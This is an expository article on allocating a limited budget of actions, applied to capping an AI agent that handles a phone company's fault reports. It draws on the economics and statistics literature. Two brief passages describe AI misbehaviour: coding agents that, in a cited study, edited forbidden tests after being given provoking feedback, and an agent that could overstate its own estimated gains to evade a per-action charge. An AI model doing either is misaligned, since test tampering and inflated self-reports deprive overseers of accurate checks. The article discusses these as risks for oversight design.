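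Luedtke and van der Laan note that this all-or-nothing version is a case of the knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every large instance quickly. The lottery turns it into the fractional knapsack problem, which is easy because one may pack part of an item. The solution goes back to Dantzig (1957), *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems*. The packer takes the items in decreasing order of value per unit of weight and cuts the last one to fit. At the phone company, an item is all the reports of one type, and packing half of type B means tossing a coin for each type B customer.

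Any way of picking 100 type B reports, random or not, gives the same expected total as long as the choice is unrelated to how much each report would gain. First come, first served is fine if the morning's type B faults resemble the evening's. Letting the agent pick is riskier, since it might pick the ones that are quick to close. A lottery also makes the gains easier to estimate later, because it leaves similar reports with and without an action.

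### What one more action is worth

The charge $\lambda$, introduced to solve the problem, is also the shadow price of the cap. If the cap allowed one more action, the agent would use it on the best case that had just missed out, and the total gain would rise by that case's gain.

| Actions allowed per day | Where the next action would go | Shadow price, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Type A | 8 |
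| 100 to 299 | Type B | 5 |
| 300 to 699 | Type C | 2 |
| 700 or more | Nowhere | 0 |

With a cap of 200, the company gives up 5 points for the next action it rules out. It should accept this loss to avoid harms that the estimated gains leave out only if it thinks those harms come to at least 5 points per action. The shadow price doesn't show whether they do.

Bhattacharya and Dupas also consider the reverse problem of finding the smallest number of treatments that reaches a given average outcome. To get 1,300 points, the phone company needs 200 actions if it ranks the reports and about 565 if it picks them at random. This may be the more natural way to look at ranking for a company that caps its agent because every action carries some risk, since ranking gets the same benefit with about 365 fewer chances of a serious mistake.

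### When actions differ in cost

So far every action has used one unit of the cap. Suppose type A faults now require four units each, perhaps because they involve riskier changes, while the others still require one. If the company still ranks by gain alone, it uses 200 units on 50 type A reports and gains 400 points, when it could have gained 1,000 by using them on type B.

The only change to the derivation is to charge $\lambda$ per unit of cost instead of per treatment. The planner then treats a case when $B(w) > \lambda\, c(w)$. This ranks cases by gain per unit of cost, as under a weighted cap with $c(w)$ as the weight. Type B comes first with 5 points per unit, and type A drops to 2, level with type C.

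Sun, Munro and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, give an example from intensive care. Admission raises one kind of patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and requires a 20-day stay. It raises another kind's chance by 5 points and requires a 5-day stay. A hospital that ranks patients by how much they gain would admit the first kind. With 100 beds, it would save one patient every two days, whereas admitting only the second kind would save one every day.

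In that example the hospital knows how long each kind of patient stays. Often the cost becomes clear only afterwards. A gym that gives away a free month, to take another of their examples, can't know whether a new customer will come five times or every day. Sun and colleagues prove that the best rule in such cases ranks by the ratio of two averages, the expected gain over the expected additional cost:

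$$\rho(w) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid W = w]}{\mathbb{E}[C_1 - C_0 \mid W = w]},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_0$ are the costs with and without treatment. If cases tie at the cutoff, a lottery again divides what is left.

A type's ratio should be its average gain divided by its average work, because averaging the ratios of past cases can give the wrong ranking. Suppose a fifth type of report always gains 4 points, but half of these reports take the agent one unit of work and half take nine, and nobody can tell which beforehand. The individual ratios are 4 and about 0.44, which average 2.2, so the new type seems slightly better than type C, whose ratio is 2. But a report of the new type takes 5 units on average, so the right figure is $4/5 = 0.8$. Spending 100 units on the new type clears about 20 reports for 80 points, while spending them on type C gains 200. Averaging ratios overrates work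 that usually takes little effort but occasionally takes a lot, as could easily happen with an agent that sometimes gets stuck.

Some earlier methods multiply the cost by a weight, subtract the result from the benefit, and fit a rule to the difference. Sun and colleagues prefer to rank the cases first and apply the budget afterwards. Changing the budget then only moves the cutoff, so every case treated under a small budget is also treated under a larger one. If a manager raises the cap at noon, the agent continues down the list, and its morning actions would also have been chosen under the higher cap. A rule fitted separately for each weight doesn't guarantee this, because errors in a finite sample can drop some cases even as the budget grows.

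Not acting may also cost money. Qiu, Carone and Luedtke (2022), in *Individualized treatment rules under stochastic treatment cost constraints*, therefore distinguish a cap on the additional cost of treatment from a cap on total cost, which includes usual care for everyone else. If usual care for all 1,000 fault reports costs $2,000 a day and each agent action adds $1, a total cap of $2,200 a day allows 200 actions. The solution is still to rank reports by gain per dollar of additional cost, but the budget is what remains after usual care. The rule can also use fewer characteristics than the analysis behind it, so the company could use customers' payment histories to estimate the gains and still let the agent see only the type of fault.

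Their result requires treatment to cost more than usual care. That is true in most of medicine, but an AI agent may well be cheaper than the staff who would otherwise do the work. Suppose there are 1,000 reports, and each costs $2 if staff handle it and 50 cents if the agent does. Every action then saves $1.50, so to keep total spending on staff and the agent within $1,700, the agent must take at least 200 actions. A company that caps total spending to restrain its agent could therefore make it act more.

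### A floor as well as a cap

Companies can also set a minimum deliberately, for instance by promising an AI supplier a certain volume of work. Cerulli (2026), in *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, a paper from May 2026, studies a spending cap together with a minimum number of people to treat. Its main example is an employment agency that has a limited training budget but also has to reach a sufficient share of the unemployed. With two constraints there are two shadow prices, $\lambda$ for a unit of budget and $\nu$ for the minimum, and the best rule treats a case when

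$$B(w) + \nu \ge \lambda\, c(w).$$

The minimum works like a bonus of $\nu$ points for every treatment. When it doesn't bind, $\nu$ is zero and the rule goes back to ranking by gain over cost.

With the costs from before (four units for type A and one for the rest) and a budget of 700 units, the phone company can reach 2,000 points. Suppose a contract also requires at least 640 actions a day. The agent then does best by acting on all type B and C reports, 20 type A reports and 20 type D reports, for 1,940 points. The shadow prices are $\lambda = 3$ and $\nu = 4$, so one more unit of budget would add 3 points, and lowering the minimum by one action would add 4. The loss of 60 points is small, but 20 customers a day are worse off because the agent needed cases that used little budget to reach the minimum. Cerulli notes that a minimum can force treatment of cases with slightly negative gains.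 That seems a good reason not to promise a minimum number of actions in an AI system's contract.

In Cerulli's analysis, simple ranking by gain over cost remains close to the best if the minimum doesn't bind or all costs are equal. It goes wrong when the minimum binds and costs differ a lot. The paper also shows that if each item in the knapsack is a single case rather than a whole type, an optimal solution splits at most two cases. Since real cases can't be split, requiring whole ones loses some gain, but at most twice the largest gain from a single case. At the phone company that would be 16 points, however many reports come in.

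### Budgets met on average and budgets met exactly

All these rules meet the budget only on average, so the number of actions varies from day to day. If fault reports were independent draws, the company's rule would produce a mean of 200 actions a day, with a standard deviation of nearly 13. The count would be between about 175 and 225 on 95% of days and above 200 on almost half of them.

A change in the mix of cases makes this worse. If a storm brings 250 type A reports in a day and the usual 200 of type B, the same cutoff and coin toss lead to about 350 actions. Sarvet, Laurendeau and Stensrud point out in *Optimal regimes with limited resources* (2024) that, among rules of this kind, only those that treat people at random are certain to keep to an average budget in any population. Any rule that targets particular cases relies on knowing how common they are.

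They argue that this is the wrong kind of rule for real scarcity. A hospital with five free beds can't admit six patients today and make up for it tomorrow. In practice, hospitals rank everyone who is waiting. New York's guidelines for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic, for example, use an organ failure score, so whether a patient gets a ventilator also depends on the other patients' scores. Sarvet and colleagues define rules that use the characteristics of everyone in a group to rank them, then hand out exactly the number of treatments available. Under their assumptions, ranking by gain is still best. Their main result requires every treatment to be used, even on people it would harm, but an extension allows some to go unused.

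Their second objection is that the usual methods treat each patient's record as independent of the others. In a hospital short of beds, admitting one patient can mean refusing another, and doctors compare patients before they decide. Sarvet and colleagues reanalyse data based on a study of 13,011 patients whom 48 British hospitals assessed for intensive care. A bed was free for only 27.3% of them when they arrived, yet earlier analyses of the same data assumed independence.

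This can make the margins of error too narrow, and it can also keep an estimate from ever settling on the right answer, however many patients the data include. Their paper describes a case where that happens because nearly all or nearly none of the patients with certain characteristics get the treatment in any single run of the allocation. One remedy is to have many small groups, each with its own supply and only weak links to the others. The phone company's logs will have the same problem once the cap applies, since a change at nine in the morning leaves one fewer action for customers at four in the afternoon. Several months of days with 200 actions each would come fairly close to the remedy, whereas one long period with a single budget would not. Even with daily budgets, the company's agent would probably break the paper's assumption that treating one patient affects others only by changing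 whether they get treated, because the agent also shortens the queue for staff.

In the intensive care data, ranking patients by clinical risk gave lower estimated survival than ranking them by estimated gain, at realistic numbers of beds. In a simulated group of 20 patients whom the hospital ranks by organ failure, an estimated 14.1 survive for 90 days if there are five beds, but only 13.3 if everyone gets a bed. Prompt admission apparently harms some patients, though the data are observational, so unrecorded differences between patients may explain part of these results. A company would make a mistake similar to ranking patients by risk if it sent its agent to the most urgent faults without checking whether the agent handles them better than staff do.

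Sarvet and colleagues prove that their ranking rule approaches the standard rule as the group grows, provided that the number of treatments grows in proportion and the new cases resemble the old ones. The cutoff and the lottery are then the same as in the standard rule, and under further conditions so are the methods for estimating the rule's value. With 20 reports and $\kappa = 0.2$, the standard deviation is 1.8 actions around a mean of 4, so the standard rule can't be relied on to keep to a budget. With 100,000 reports, it is 126 around a mean of 20,000, or about 0.6%. The *share* of cases treated therefore becomes stable, but the count still exceeds 20,000 on nearly half the days, and typically by more actions than in a small group.

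### Keeping to a hard cap

A hard cap on an AI system is a count, so even a very large company can't rely on the standard rule alone to stay within it. If the phone company aimed lower, setting its cutoff and lottery for 176 actions a day, it would exceed the cap of 200 on only about 2% of days. But on an average day it would give up 24 type B actions, worth 120 points in total.

Ranking the whole batch avoids both problems. The company would collect the day's reports and let the agent act on the best 200 at midnight. On a day with few type A reports, the agent would take more of type B, so the average stays at 1,300 points and the count never exceeds 200. But a customer whose line fails at breakfast would wait until midnight, and the wait may well reduce the gain from acting.

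When costs vary, *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* offers a similar procedure. The planner treats cases in descending order of priority, adds up the actual costs, and stops when the remaining budget is no more than the maximum cost of one treatment. This works only if leaving a case untreated uses none of the budget, the cost of a treatment has a known upper limit, and each cost becomes known soon after the treatment. If costs become known late, the planner has to set the cutoff from earlier data, and the budget holds only on average. Account changes and tokens meet the last condition because a program can count them almost immediately. The staff time spent repairing the agent's mistakes doesn't, since a wrong tariff may be discovered only with the next bill. The company can therefore enforce a hard cap on changes but can only aim at a target for repair costs.

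If customers can't wait for a batch, the agent can use the cutoff and the coin toss as reports arrive, with a counter that blocks every action after the 200th. On ordinary days, the counter blocks action on about five reports a day on average, some of them type A, and the agent loses only about 33 points. On the day of the storm, though, the agent would use up its 200 actions a little over halfway through the day, about 57 of them on type B, and more than 100 type A customers would call after the actions ran out. The day's total would be about 1,430 points, compared with 1,600 if the agent had saved every action for type A. The cutoff therefore needs to rise as soon as it's clear that the day is unusual.

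## Estimating the gains and testing whether ranking helps

A real phone company would have to estimate its table of gains. If the estimates are poor, ranking may do no better than a lottery, and the company won't notice unless it checks. Usually, the company gathers data in which similar reports sometimes got an action and sometimes didn't, estimates the gain for each kind of report, and sets the cutoff that fits its cap. It then estimates the resulting rule's value on data it didn't use to build the rule.

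### Getting comparable cases

Randomising is the simplest way to get comparable cases. The Kenyan HIV trial offered cash to people at random, so those who got the offer and those who didn't were alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. The gain for self-employed people, for instance, is the difference in success rates between self-employed people who got the offer and those who didn't.

Many organisations have only old records, and these can mislead. *Targeting resources efficiently and justifiably by combining causal machine learning and theory* (Gur Ali, 2022) describes hospital data in which pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk because hospitals treated them under a stricter protocol. The phone company would have a similar problem if its agent had been choosing its own reports and had preferred the easy ones, because those would have gone well anyway.

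The company can adjust for this by comparing reports that were alike in every recorded respect. This works only if the records include everything that affected both the choice and the outcome, and if the agent had some chance of acting on each kind of report and some chance of leaving it to staff. If the agent has always acted on type A reports, the company has none that were left to staff for comparison. As Gur Ali notes, nobody can check the estimates directly, because the effect on a single case is unobservable. An AI agent has an advantage over a doctor here because the company can log everything the agent read before it chose.

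### Doubly robust estimation

One way to estimate a gain is to fit a model that predicts the outcome with and without the action, and take the difference. This goes wrong if the model is wrong. Another is to skip the model and weight each outcome by one over the probability of the treatment that the case received. This needs only the probabilities, but it tends to be noisy. Doubly robust estimation combines the two by computing a score for each case:

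$$\hat\Gamma = \hat\mu_1(w) - \hat\mu_0(w) + \frac{a\,\big(y - \hat\mu_1(w)\big)}{\hat\pi(w)} - \frac{(1-a)\,\big(y - \hat\mu_0(w)\big)}{1 - \hat\pi(w)}.$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the agent acted and 0 if it held back, $y$ is the outcome, $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are the predicted outcomes with and without the action, and $\hat\pi$ is the probability of acting. The score starts from the predicted gain and corrects it using the model's error on the observed outcome.

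Suppose type B reports end at 12 points on average if the agent acts and at 7 if it doesn't, and a coin toss decides whether it acts. A poor model predicts 10 and 7, a gain of 3. When the agent acts, the outcome is on average 2 points better than predicted. Dividing those 2 points by the probability of acting, 0.5, gives 4, and adding the predicted gain of 3 gives an average score of 7. When the agent doesn't act, the prediction is right on average, so the average score is 3. The average over all reports is 5, which is the true gain. A single score can be far from the true gain. For example, a report that ended at 14 after the agent acted would score 11.

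The estimate is also protected if the predictions are right but the assumed probabilities are wrong, because the prediction errors then average out to zero whatever one divides them by. So only one of the two has to be right, at least in a large sample. In a randomised experiment the company sets the probabilities itself, so a bad prediction model only adds noise.

### Cross-fitting

Suppose the company sorts its reports into 20 types that all have a true gain of 2 points, and it estimates each gain with a standard error of 1 point. The four types with the highest estimates will appear to gain about 3.3 points on average because of luck in the estimates. If the company evaluated its ranking on the same data, it would conclude that ranking adds 1.3 points per action when ranking adds nothing.

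Setting half the data aside for the evaluation would prevent this, but would leave less data for building the ranking. Cross-fitting uses all the data for both purposes. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, a study of reminders to college students, split their sample at random into ten parts. For each part, they estimated gains from the other nine, ranked the students in the part they had left out, and used those students' outcomes to test the ranking. Then they averaged the results over the ten parts. Each student therefore helps to build nine rankings and to test the remaining one. This gives the average value of ten slightly different rules, not the value of the single rule a college would then use.

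### The value curve and the straight line

The value curve shows the expected outcome under the best rule for each budget. At the phone company, a cap of 100 gains 800 points a day, a cap of 300 gains 1,800, and a cap of 700 gains 2,600. A lottery gains 2.3 points per action whatever the cap, so the same caps gain 230, 690 and 1,610 points, which lie on a straight line. The gap between the curve and the line is the gain from ranking. If all reports had the same gain, there would be no gap.

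Montoya and colleagues drew this curve for the 1,189 people in the Kenyan trial. They estimated the gains with SuperLearner, a method that tries many models and weights them by how well they predict cases left out of the fitting. Of the 30 candidate models, 26 used a single characteristic each. Three of those got all the weight: whether the person walked more than 5 km to the clinic (53%), was self-employed (37%) and worked for wages (10%). They then built a rule for each budget from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, and estimated its value with cross-fitting. In the table, the lottery column gives values on the straight line between the two end points.

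| Share of people who can get cash | Success with ranking | Success with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| 10% | 68.6% | 67.6% |
| 20% | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| 30% | 71.2% | 69.7% |
| 40% | 70.7% | 70.8% |
| 50% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| 60% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| 70% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| 80% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| 90% | 75.6% | 76.1% |
| 100% | 77.2% | 77.2% |

Success rose from 66.55% with no cash to 77.20% with cash for everyone. A line fitted through the ranked results starts 0.65 points higher than the lottery's and rises by about 0.95 points for every ten points of budget, compared with 1.07 for the lottery. A higher start and a flatter slope would be expected if ranking helped at small budgets, but the 95% intervals for both differences include zero. The interval for the starting point, −0.08 to 3.87 points, only just does. Montoya and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence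 that ranking beats a lottery.

Their cost figures, however, seem to show that ranking helps. Compared with standard care for everyone, each extra success cost $1.90 (95% interval $1.01 to $2.79) when the budget covered 10% of people, and $5.40 ($2.72 to $8.08) when it covered everyone. Under a lottery, costs and extra successes would both grow in proportion to the budget, so the cost per success would stay the same.

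Both results can be true, partly because they concern different parts of the curve. The few patients who walk more than 5 km to the clinic have by far the largest estimated gains, so ranking could help a lot at a 10% budget and very little after that. The cost comparison is between the 10% budget and full coverage, while the test on the whole curve fits one straight line to eleven budgets, so an advantage at one end barely changes the line. The table is consistent with this explanation, since ranking is ahead up to a budget of 30% and level or slightly behind from 40% on.

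The cost ratios also depend on the cost per recipient, which the test on the curve ignores. That cost may have varied, because people got the money only for visits on time. Montoya and colleagues also calculated the cost ratios using an estimator without cross-fitting, which probably makes the small budget look better than it is. In the cross-fitted results, a 10% budget raises success by 1.63 points across the population. That is about 16 points per recipient, or 1.6 times the figure for full coverage, whereas the cost ratios imply 2.8 times as many successes per dollar.

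A test that finds no clear difference hasn't shown that there is none. Each ranked estimate in the table has a margin of error of more than 3 points, while the largest gap between the columns is about 1.4 points. Estimated success even falls when the budget grows from 30% to 40%, which can't be right if cash helps every group. On balance, the trial gives a weak reason to offer the first transfers to people who live far from the clinic. The phone company should be able to get a much clearer answer, because it receives nearly as many reports in a day as the trial had patients.

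### Testing a ranking with one number

The Qini curve, which comes from marketing, is closely related to the value curve. It plots the total gain from treating a growing share of cases in ranked order, and it continues to the last case even if acting there does harm. At the phone company, it climbs to 2,600 points at 700 actions and falls back to 2,300 at 1,000, where it meets the lottery's line. The Qini coefficient is the area between the curve and the line. Here it is 765 points a day, the average amount ranking adds over all caps from 0 to 1,000. *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules* (2023) extends the idea to several treatments with different costs. As its budget grows, an agent might move some reports from a cheap line test to a more expensive repair, starting where the extra gain per extra dollar is highest.

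Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, define a whole family of such measures. Let $\mathrm{TOC}(u)$ be the average gain among the top share $u$ of the ranking, minus the average gain among all cases. At the phone company, this is 5.7 points for the top tenth, 3.7 for the top 30% and zero for everyone. A rank-weighted average treatment effect is

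$$\int_0^1 \alpha(u)\,\mathrm{TOC}(u)\,du$$

for some choice of weights $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha(u) = u$ gives the Qini coefficient, and setting $\alpha(u) = 1$ gives a measure that puts much more emphasis on the very top of the ranking. In their simulations, the Qini coefficient was better at detecting gains that varied across most of the population, and the equal weights were better when only about a tenth of the cases gained anything. A company with a tight cap will probably prefer the equal weights.

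If a ranking is unrelated to the gains, every measure in the family is zero, so an analyst can test whether the estimate differs from zero. A result near zero can mean either that all cases gain about the same or that the ranking fails to find the ones that gain more.

Yadlowsky and colleagues used two large trials of intensive blood pressure treatment, SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, learning rankings from one and testing them on the other. They found no significant evidence that any ranking identified patients who benefited more. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports a far more favourable analysis based on SPRINT. Treating people with positive estimated gains cut cardiovascular risk by 9.36 percentage points, compared with 1.65 points for treating people with a systolic blood pressure of 130 or more. The two analyses use different measures. Also, everyone in ACCORD-BP had type 2 diabetes,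 while nobody in SPRINT had diabetes, so a ranking could work in one trial and fail in the other. Still, a company should put more trust in a test on a separate set of cases, since its agent will work on new ones.

### Those at highest risk and those who gain most

Ranking by risk is popular because it needs no experiment. An analyst only has to predict how each case would turn out without treatment, then treat those with the worst predicted outcomes first. These predictions don't show whether those cases would also gain the most from treatment.

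In the student experiment, Athey and colleagues studied 25,167 students at three community colleges in New York in 2017. Half of them got texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid, and the reminders raised on-time filing by 6.4 percentage points from a base of about 37%. They then estimated the effect of reminding only half of a college's students. Choosing those with the highest estimated gains would raise filing from 36.5% to 41.2%, about 68% of the benefit of reminding everyone. Choosing those least likely to file would raise it to only about 38.5%, less than a third of the benefit. That would be worse than choosing half the students at random, which would bring filing to just under 40% and achieve half the benefit.

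A reminder seems to work best on students who were close to filing anyway. The best rule in the study used a simple model based on this idea, which assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by the same factor. A reminder that takes one student from 50% to 57% would then take another from 5% to only 6.5%. Reminding the half of students with the largest predicted gains achieved about 75% of the full benefit, more than the flexible machine-learning method did. The machine-learning method also exaggerated the differences between students, which were really only about 55–79% as large as it estimated. Such exaggeration does little harm to a ranking, but it distorts the shadow price, which depends on the size of the gains as well as their order.

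Gains are often hard to predict. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) used doubly robust scores to compare ranking by estimated gain with ranking by risk in five randomised trials. The trials covered grants for very poor families in India, job training, licorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and class sizes in Tennessee. Ranking by estimated gain was clearly better only for class sizes. When the gain-based ranking also used the outcomes, to imitate a much better model, it did better in all five trials. It usually stayed ahead even when they distorted the data to imitate records from outside a trial. That is encouraging for a company that has only old logs, provided that the type of report does predict the gain.

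Sometimes the scarce resource is the time of a supervisor who can overrule the agent, rather than the action itself. Levis, Ben-Michael and Kennedy (2024), in *Intervention effects based on potential benefit*, show that the supervisor's time should then go to cases ranked by the size of the gain multiplied by the probability of a wrong choice without intervention. Suppose the agent, left alone, acts on 95% of type A reports and half of type C. Supervision adds an average of $0.05 \times 8 = 0.4$ points on a type A report and $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ point on a type C report, so the supervisor should look at type C first.

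### Withholding some of the agent's actions

The phone company could estimate its gains by randomly withholding some of the actions its agent is permitted to take. Whenever the agent proposes to act on a report, a program sends the report to staff instead with a probability of, say, 10%. The program logs the type of report, the probability and, later, the outcome. Ideally the staff don't know which reports the program diverted, because they might treat those differently.

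A cap reduces the loss from this, because the agent can use a withheld action elsewhere. With a cap of 200, the coin toss for type B already gives the company a randomised comparison without losing any points. Withholding ten type A actions a day frees ten for type B, at a loss of 3 points each. To learn about types C and D, the agent has to act on some of those as well. Moving ten actions a day from type B to type C loses another 30 points, and moving ten to type D loses another 60. The whole experiment loses 120 of the usual 1,300 points a day, and half of this loss comes from type D, where the company expects to do slight harm.

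Withholding more actions gives a quicker answer but costs more overall. If outcomes for type A reports have a standard deviation of 20 points, withholding 10% takes about 30 days to pin the gain down to within 2.4 points either way, and gives up 900 points. Withholding half takes about 11 days and gives up 1,650. (Both figures ignore the dependence between reports that share a daily cap.)

*Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) examines the same trade-off with data from the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its best designs often achieved 90% of the greatest possible success at treating high-need people, and needed at most about twice as many people as a full trial to estimate the average effect. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) suggests randomising which priority queue an applicant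 joins instead of the treatment itself. This works like an ordinary randomised trial within each level of need if earlier treatments don't influence who arrives. Otherwise, the comparison gives the effect only for people whose treatment depended on their queue.

An experiment that withholds a few actions measures the gain from one action while everything else continues as usual. In their work on reviewing an agent's tool calls, Sawarni and colleagues distinguish the effect of one review when later reviews remain random from the effect of one review with none to follow, and from the effect of reviewing every call of a certain kind. A review can change what the agent does next, so adding up the effects of single reviews doesn't generally give the effect of the whole policy. Likewise, if the phone company halved its cap, the staff's queue would grow, and the gains the company had measured under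 the old cap might no longer apply.

### Trials that randomised an AI system's interventions

A few trials published in 2026 randomise what an AI system does on each occasion. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students on a machine learning course. After grading an answer, the teaching assistant was randomly shown either a draft of written feedback from an AI model or no draft. The drafts raised the share of answers that got feedback by 10.8 percentage points, with no sign that students found the feedback less useful. They also added about 10.6 seconds per answer to the time that teaching assistants spent on feedback. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), psychotherapy students practised with an AI system that chose at random among four kinds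 of review after every session, two of them with AI feedback, so each student contributes many comparisons.

Larger trials have randomised people instead. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports an August 2024 experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent on the chats it could take and handled the rest themselves. Earlier that year, Alibaba gave some of 5,940 new service workers an assistant that suggested replies, in a trial covering about 2.56 million chats and reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026). Randomising by worker gives far fewer independent comparisons than there are chats. But it can detect effects on the other chats that the same worker handles, which randomising each chat would tend to hide. The phone company could do the same by switching its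 agent's permissions on and off for whole teams.

Medicine has many more trials of AI. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviews 54 randomised trials, 74.1% of which had results in a positive direction. Among systems that predict risks or support decisions, the neutral and mixed results often came from alerts that interrupted clinicians and required a response. In one trial, the system found many more possibly missing diagnoses than usual practice did, but clinicians accepted few of the alerts and the quality of care didn't measurably improve. Even an accurate system can gain almost nothing by acting, so the company has to measure what happens to customers rather than how often the agent is right.

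### When withholding is unacceptable, and what it misses

Withholding an action is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps and the alternative is decent. *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs* uses a trial that randomised 6,030 people to test an electronic alert for acute kidney injury. The researchers didn't have to ask for consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect patients' welfare. That argument weakens as the expected gain grows. If a customer's line carries a medical alarm, and the agent can restore it in minutes while staff would take hours, the company shouldn't decide at random whether the agent acts. It also shouldn't make the agent take irreversible actions at random, such as releasing phone numbers, to learn their effects.

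Even a well-run experiment will probably miss rare, severe harms. Suppose one type B action in 10,000 causes a disaster that loses 50,000 points. That is an average loss of 5 points per action, which cancels the gain of 5 that the company sees on ordinary days. In 30 days with 100 type B actions each, there is about a 74% chance that no disaster happens, and the company will estimate a gain of about 5. If one does happen, the estimate drops by about 17 points to −12. Both estimates are far from the true gain of zero. After 3,000 actions without a disaster, the company can rule out, with 95% confidence, only disaster rates above about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the rate in this example.

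More data would help with harms like this one, but not with harms that the outcome score leaves out or that appear after the experiment ends. An error introduced by a software update that affects hundreds of accounts at once won't appear in data from before the update.

Another approach is to provoke failures in a test environment. Sawarni and colleagues tested coding agents that were forbidden to edit the tests for their own code. After failed attempts, they chose at random between neutral feedback and feedback designed to induce the agent to break the rule. The second kind made forbidden edits more likely in certain situations, such as when the agent had nearly finished but the tests contradicted each other. These results help a company decide which actions to restrict or check, but they don't show how often such situations arise in real work, so the company still can't convert the risk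 into points per action.

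## Setting the size of the cap

The value curve shows how much each cap would gain, but not which cap to choose. A clinic's budget determines its cap, but the phone company, which caps its agent to limit risk, has to choose the number itself. It may not need a cap at all, because it could penalize the agent for each action instead.

### Charges and caps

Suppose the company knew that the missing harms came to 3 points per action. It could subtract 3 from every estimated gain and let the agent act whenever the result was above zero. Type A would have 5 points left and type B would have 2, while types C and D would fall below zero, so the agent would act on 300 reports a day. A cap of 300 a day would have the same result, as would subtracting any amount between 2 and 5 points.

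The two differ once the mix of reports changes. Suppose type B reports double to 400 on a busy day. On a quiet day, only 60 type A and 100 type B reports come in, with types C and D as usual.

| Actions taken | Charge of 3 points | Cap of 300 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Busy day | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Quiet day | 160 | 300, of which 140 are type C | 160 |

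If every action does 3 points of harm, the charge leads to the right decisions on all three days. The cap blocks 200 type B actions on the busy day, each worth 2 points after harm, and on the quiet day it lets the agent use 140 spare actions on type C, at a net loss of 1 point each. But if the staff can check only 300 changes a day and every unchecked change does 10 points of harm, the cap is better by 1,000 points on the busy day, because the charge lets through 200 actions that lose 5 points each.

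Economists have argued about this choice for decades, mostly with pollution in mind. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) considers a planner who must name either a price or a quantity before learning what it costs a producer to comply. For the phone company, the cost of complying is the gain from the actions it gives up. Write $g$ for how fast the gain from one more action falls as the agent acts more, $h$ for how fast the harm from one more action rises, and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the shifts in gains that the company can't foresee. In these terms, Weitzman's result is that a charge beats a cap by an average of

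$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(g - h)}{2g^2}.$$

A cap works better than a charge per action if the harm from one more action rises faster than the gain from it falls. Suppose the gain from one more action falls by 1 point for every 100 actions, and that gain also shifts up or down from day to day by the same amount at every number of actions, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the harm per action is constant, the charge is better by 50 points a day. If the harm from one more action rises by 3 points for every 100 actions, the cap is better by 100 points a day.

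Charges also work badly when gains hardly fall over some range, because a small mistake in the charge greatly changes the number of actions. The phone company's gains fall in steps, so a charge of 4.9 points allows 300 actions and a charge of 5.1 allows only 100. An internal charge would also be unusual. Weitzman remarks that companies almost never run themselves on internal prices, and that Ford and General Motors tried it on a small scale and went back to ordinary planning.

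Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman restricts the planner to a single fixed price. A cap of 300 is equivalent to charging nothing for the first 300 actions and a prohibitive amount after that, and there is no particular reason to choose that schedule. If checked changes do 3 points of harm and unchecked ones do 10, the company can charge 3 points for each of the first 300 actions and 10 for each one after that. This gives the right answer on all three days in the table. It would also let the agent exceed 300 actions for a case worth 12 points, which a cap would block.

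This seems right, but it assumes a firm that knows its own costs and has to pay the charge. An AI agent doesn't pay. A program compares the charge with an estimated gain, so the result depends on how accurate the estimate is. If all the estimates are 2 points too high, type C appears to gain 4 points, and a charge of 3 lets the agent make 700 changes. Under a cap of 300, the changes still go to types A and B, because the error doesn't affect the order of the types. An agent that reported its own gains and wanted to act more could get around a charge by overstating those gains.

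Kaplow and Shavell also point out that a regulator learns about firms' costs from how they respond to a charge, but learns nothing about those costs under a fixed quantity. If a cap holds a company's agent to 300 actions a day, the company can't tell whether the agent would otherwise have used 310 or 700. Software can easily fix this by logging every action the cap blocks and its estimated gain.

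The company can also combine a fixed charge with a quantity limit. Kaplow and Shavell credit an earlier paper by Roberts and Spence with showing that the combination does better than either alone. In the table, it avoids the quiet day's losses, and it also avoids the busy day's losses if unchecked changes do 10 points of harm. The reserve in *Insuring Every Action* is such a combination. If an action costs more than what remains in the reserve, the program can replace it with a safer one or pass the decision to someone else.

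### Reasons for a cap when actions are cheap

Not knowing how much harm the actions do is, on its own, a weaker reason for a cap than it sounds, though it is probably the most common one. Uncertainty about harm drops out of Weitzman's formula, and Kaplow and Shavell show that a charge equal to the expected harm is still better than a fixed quantity. Weitzman allows one exception, which may well matter for AI agents. If gains and harms tend to be high at the same time, a charge lets the agent act most on the days when it does most damage. In the example with constant harm per action, the charge's whole advantage of 50 points disappears if harm varies with a standard deviation of 1 point and has a correlation of 0.5 with gains. A storm could raise both, because it brings many faults that are worth clearing quickly and also puts the network in a state the agent has rarely seen.

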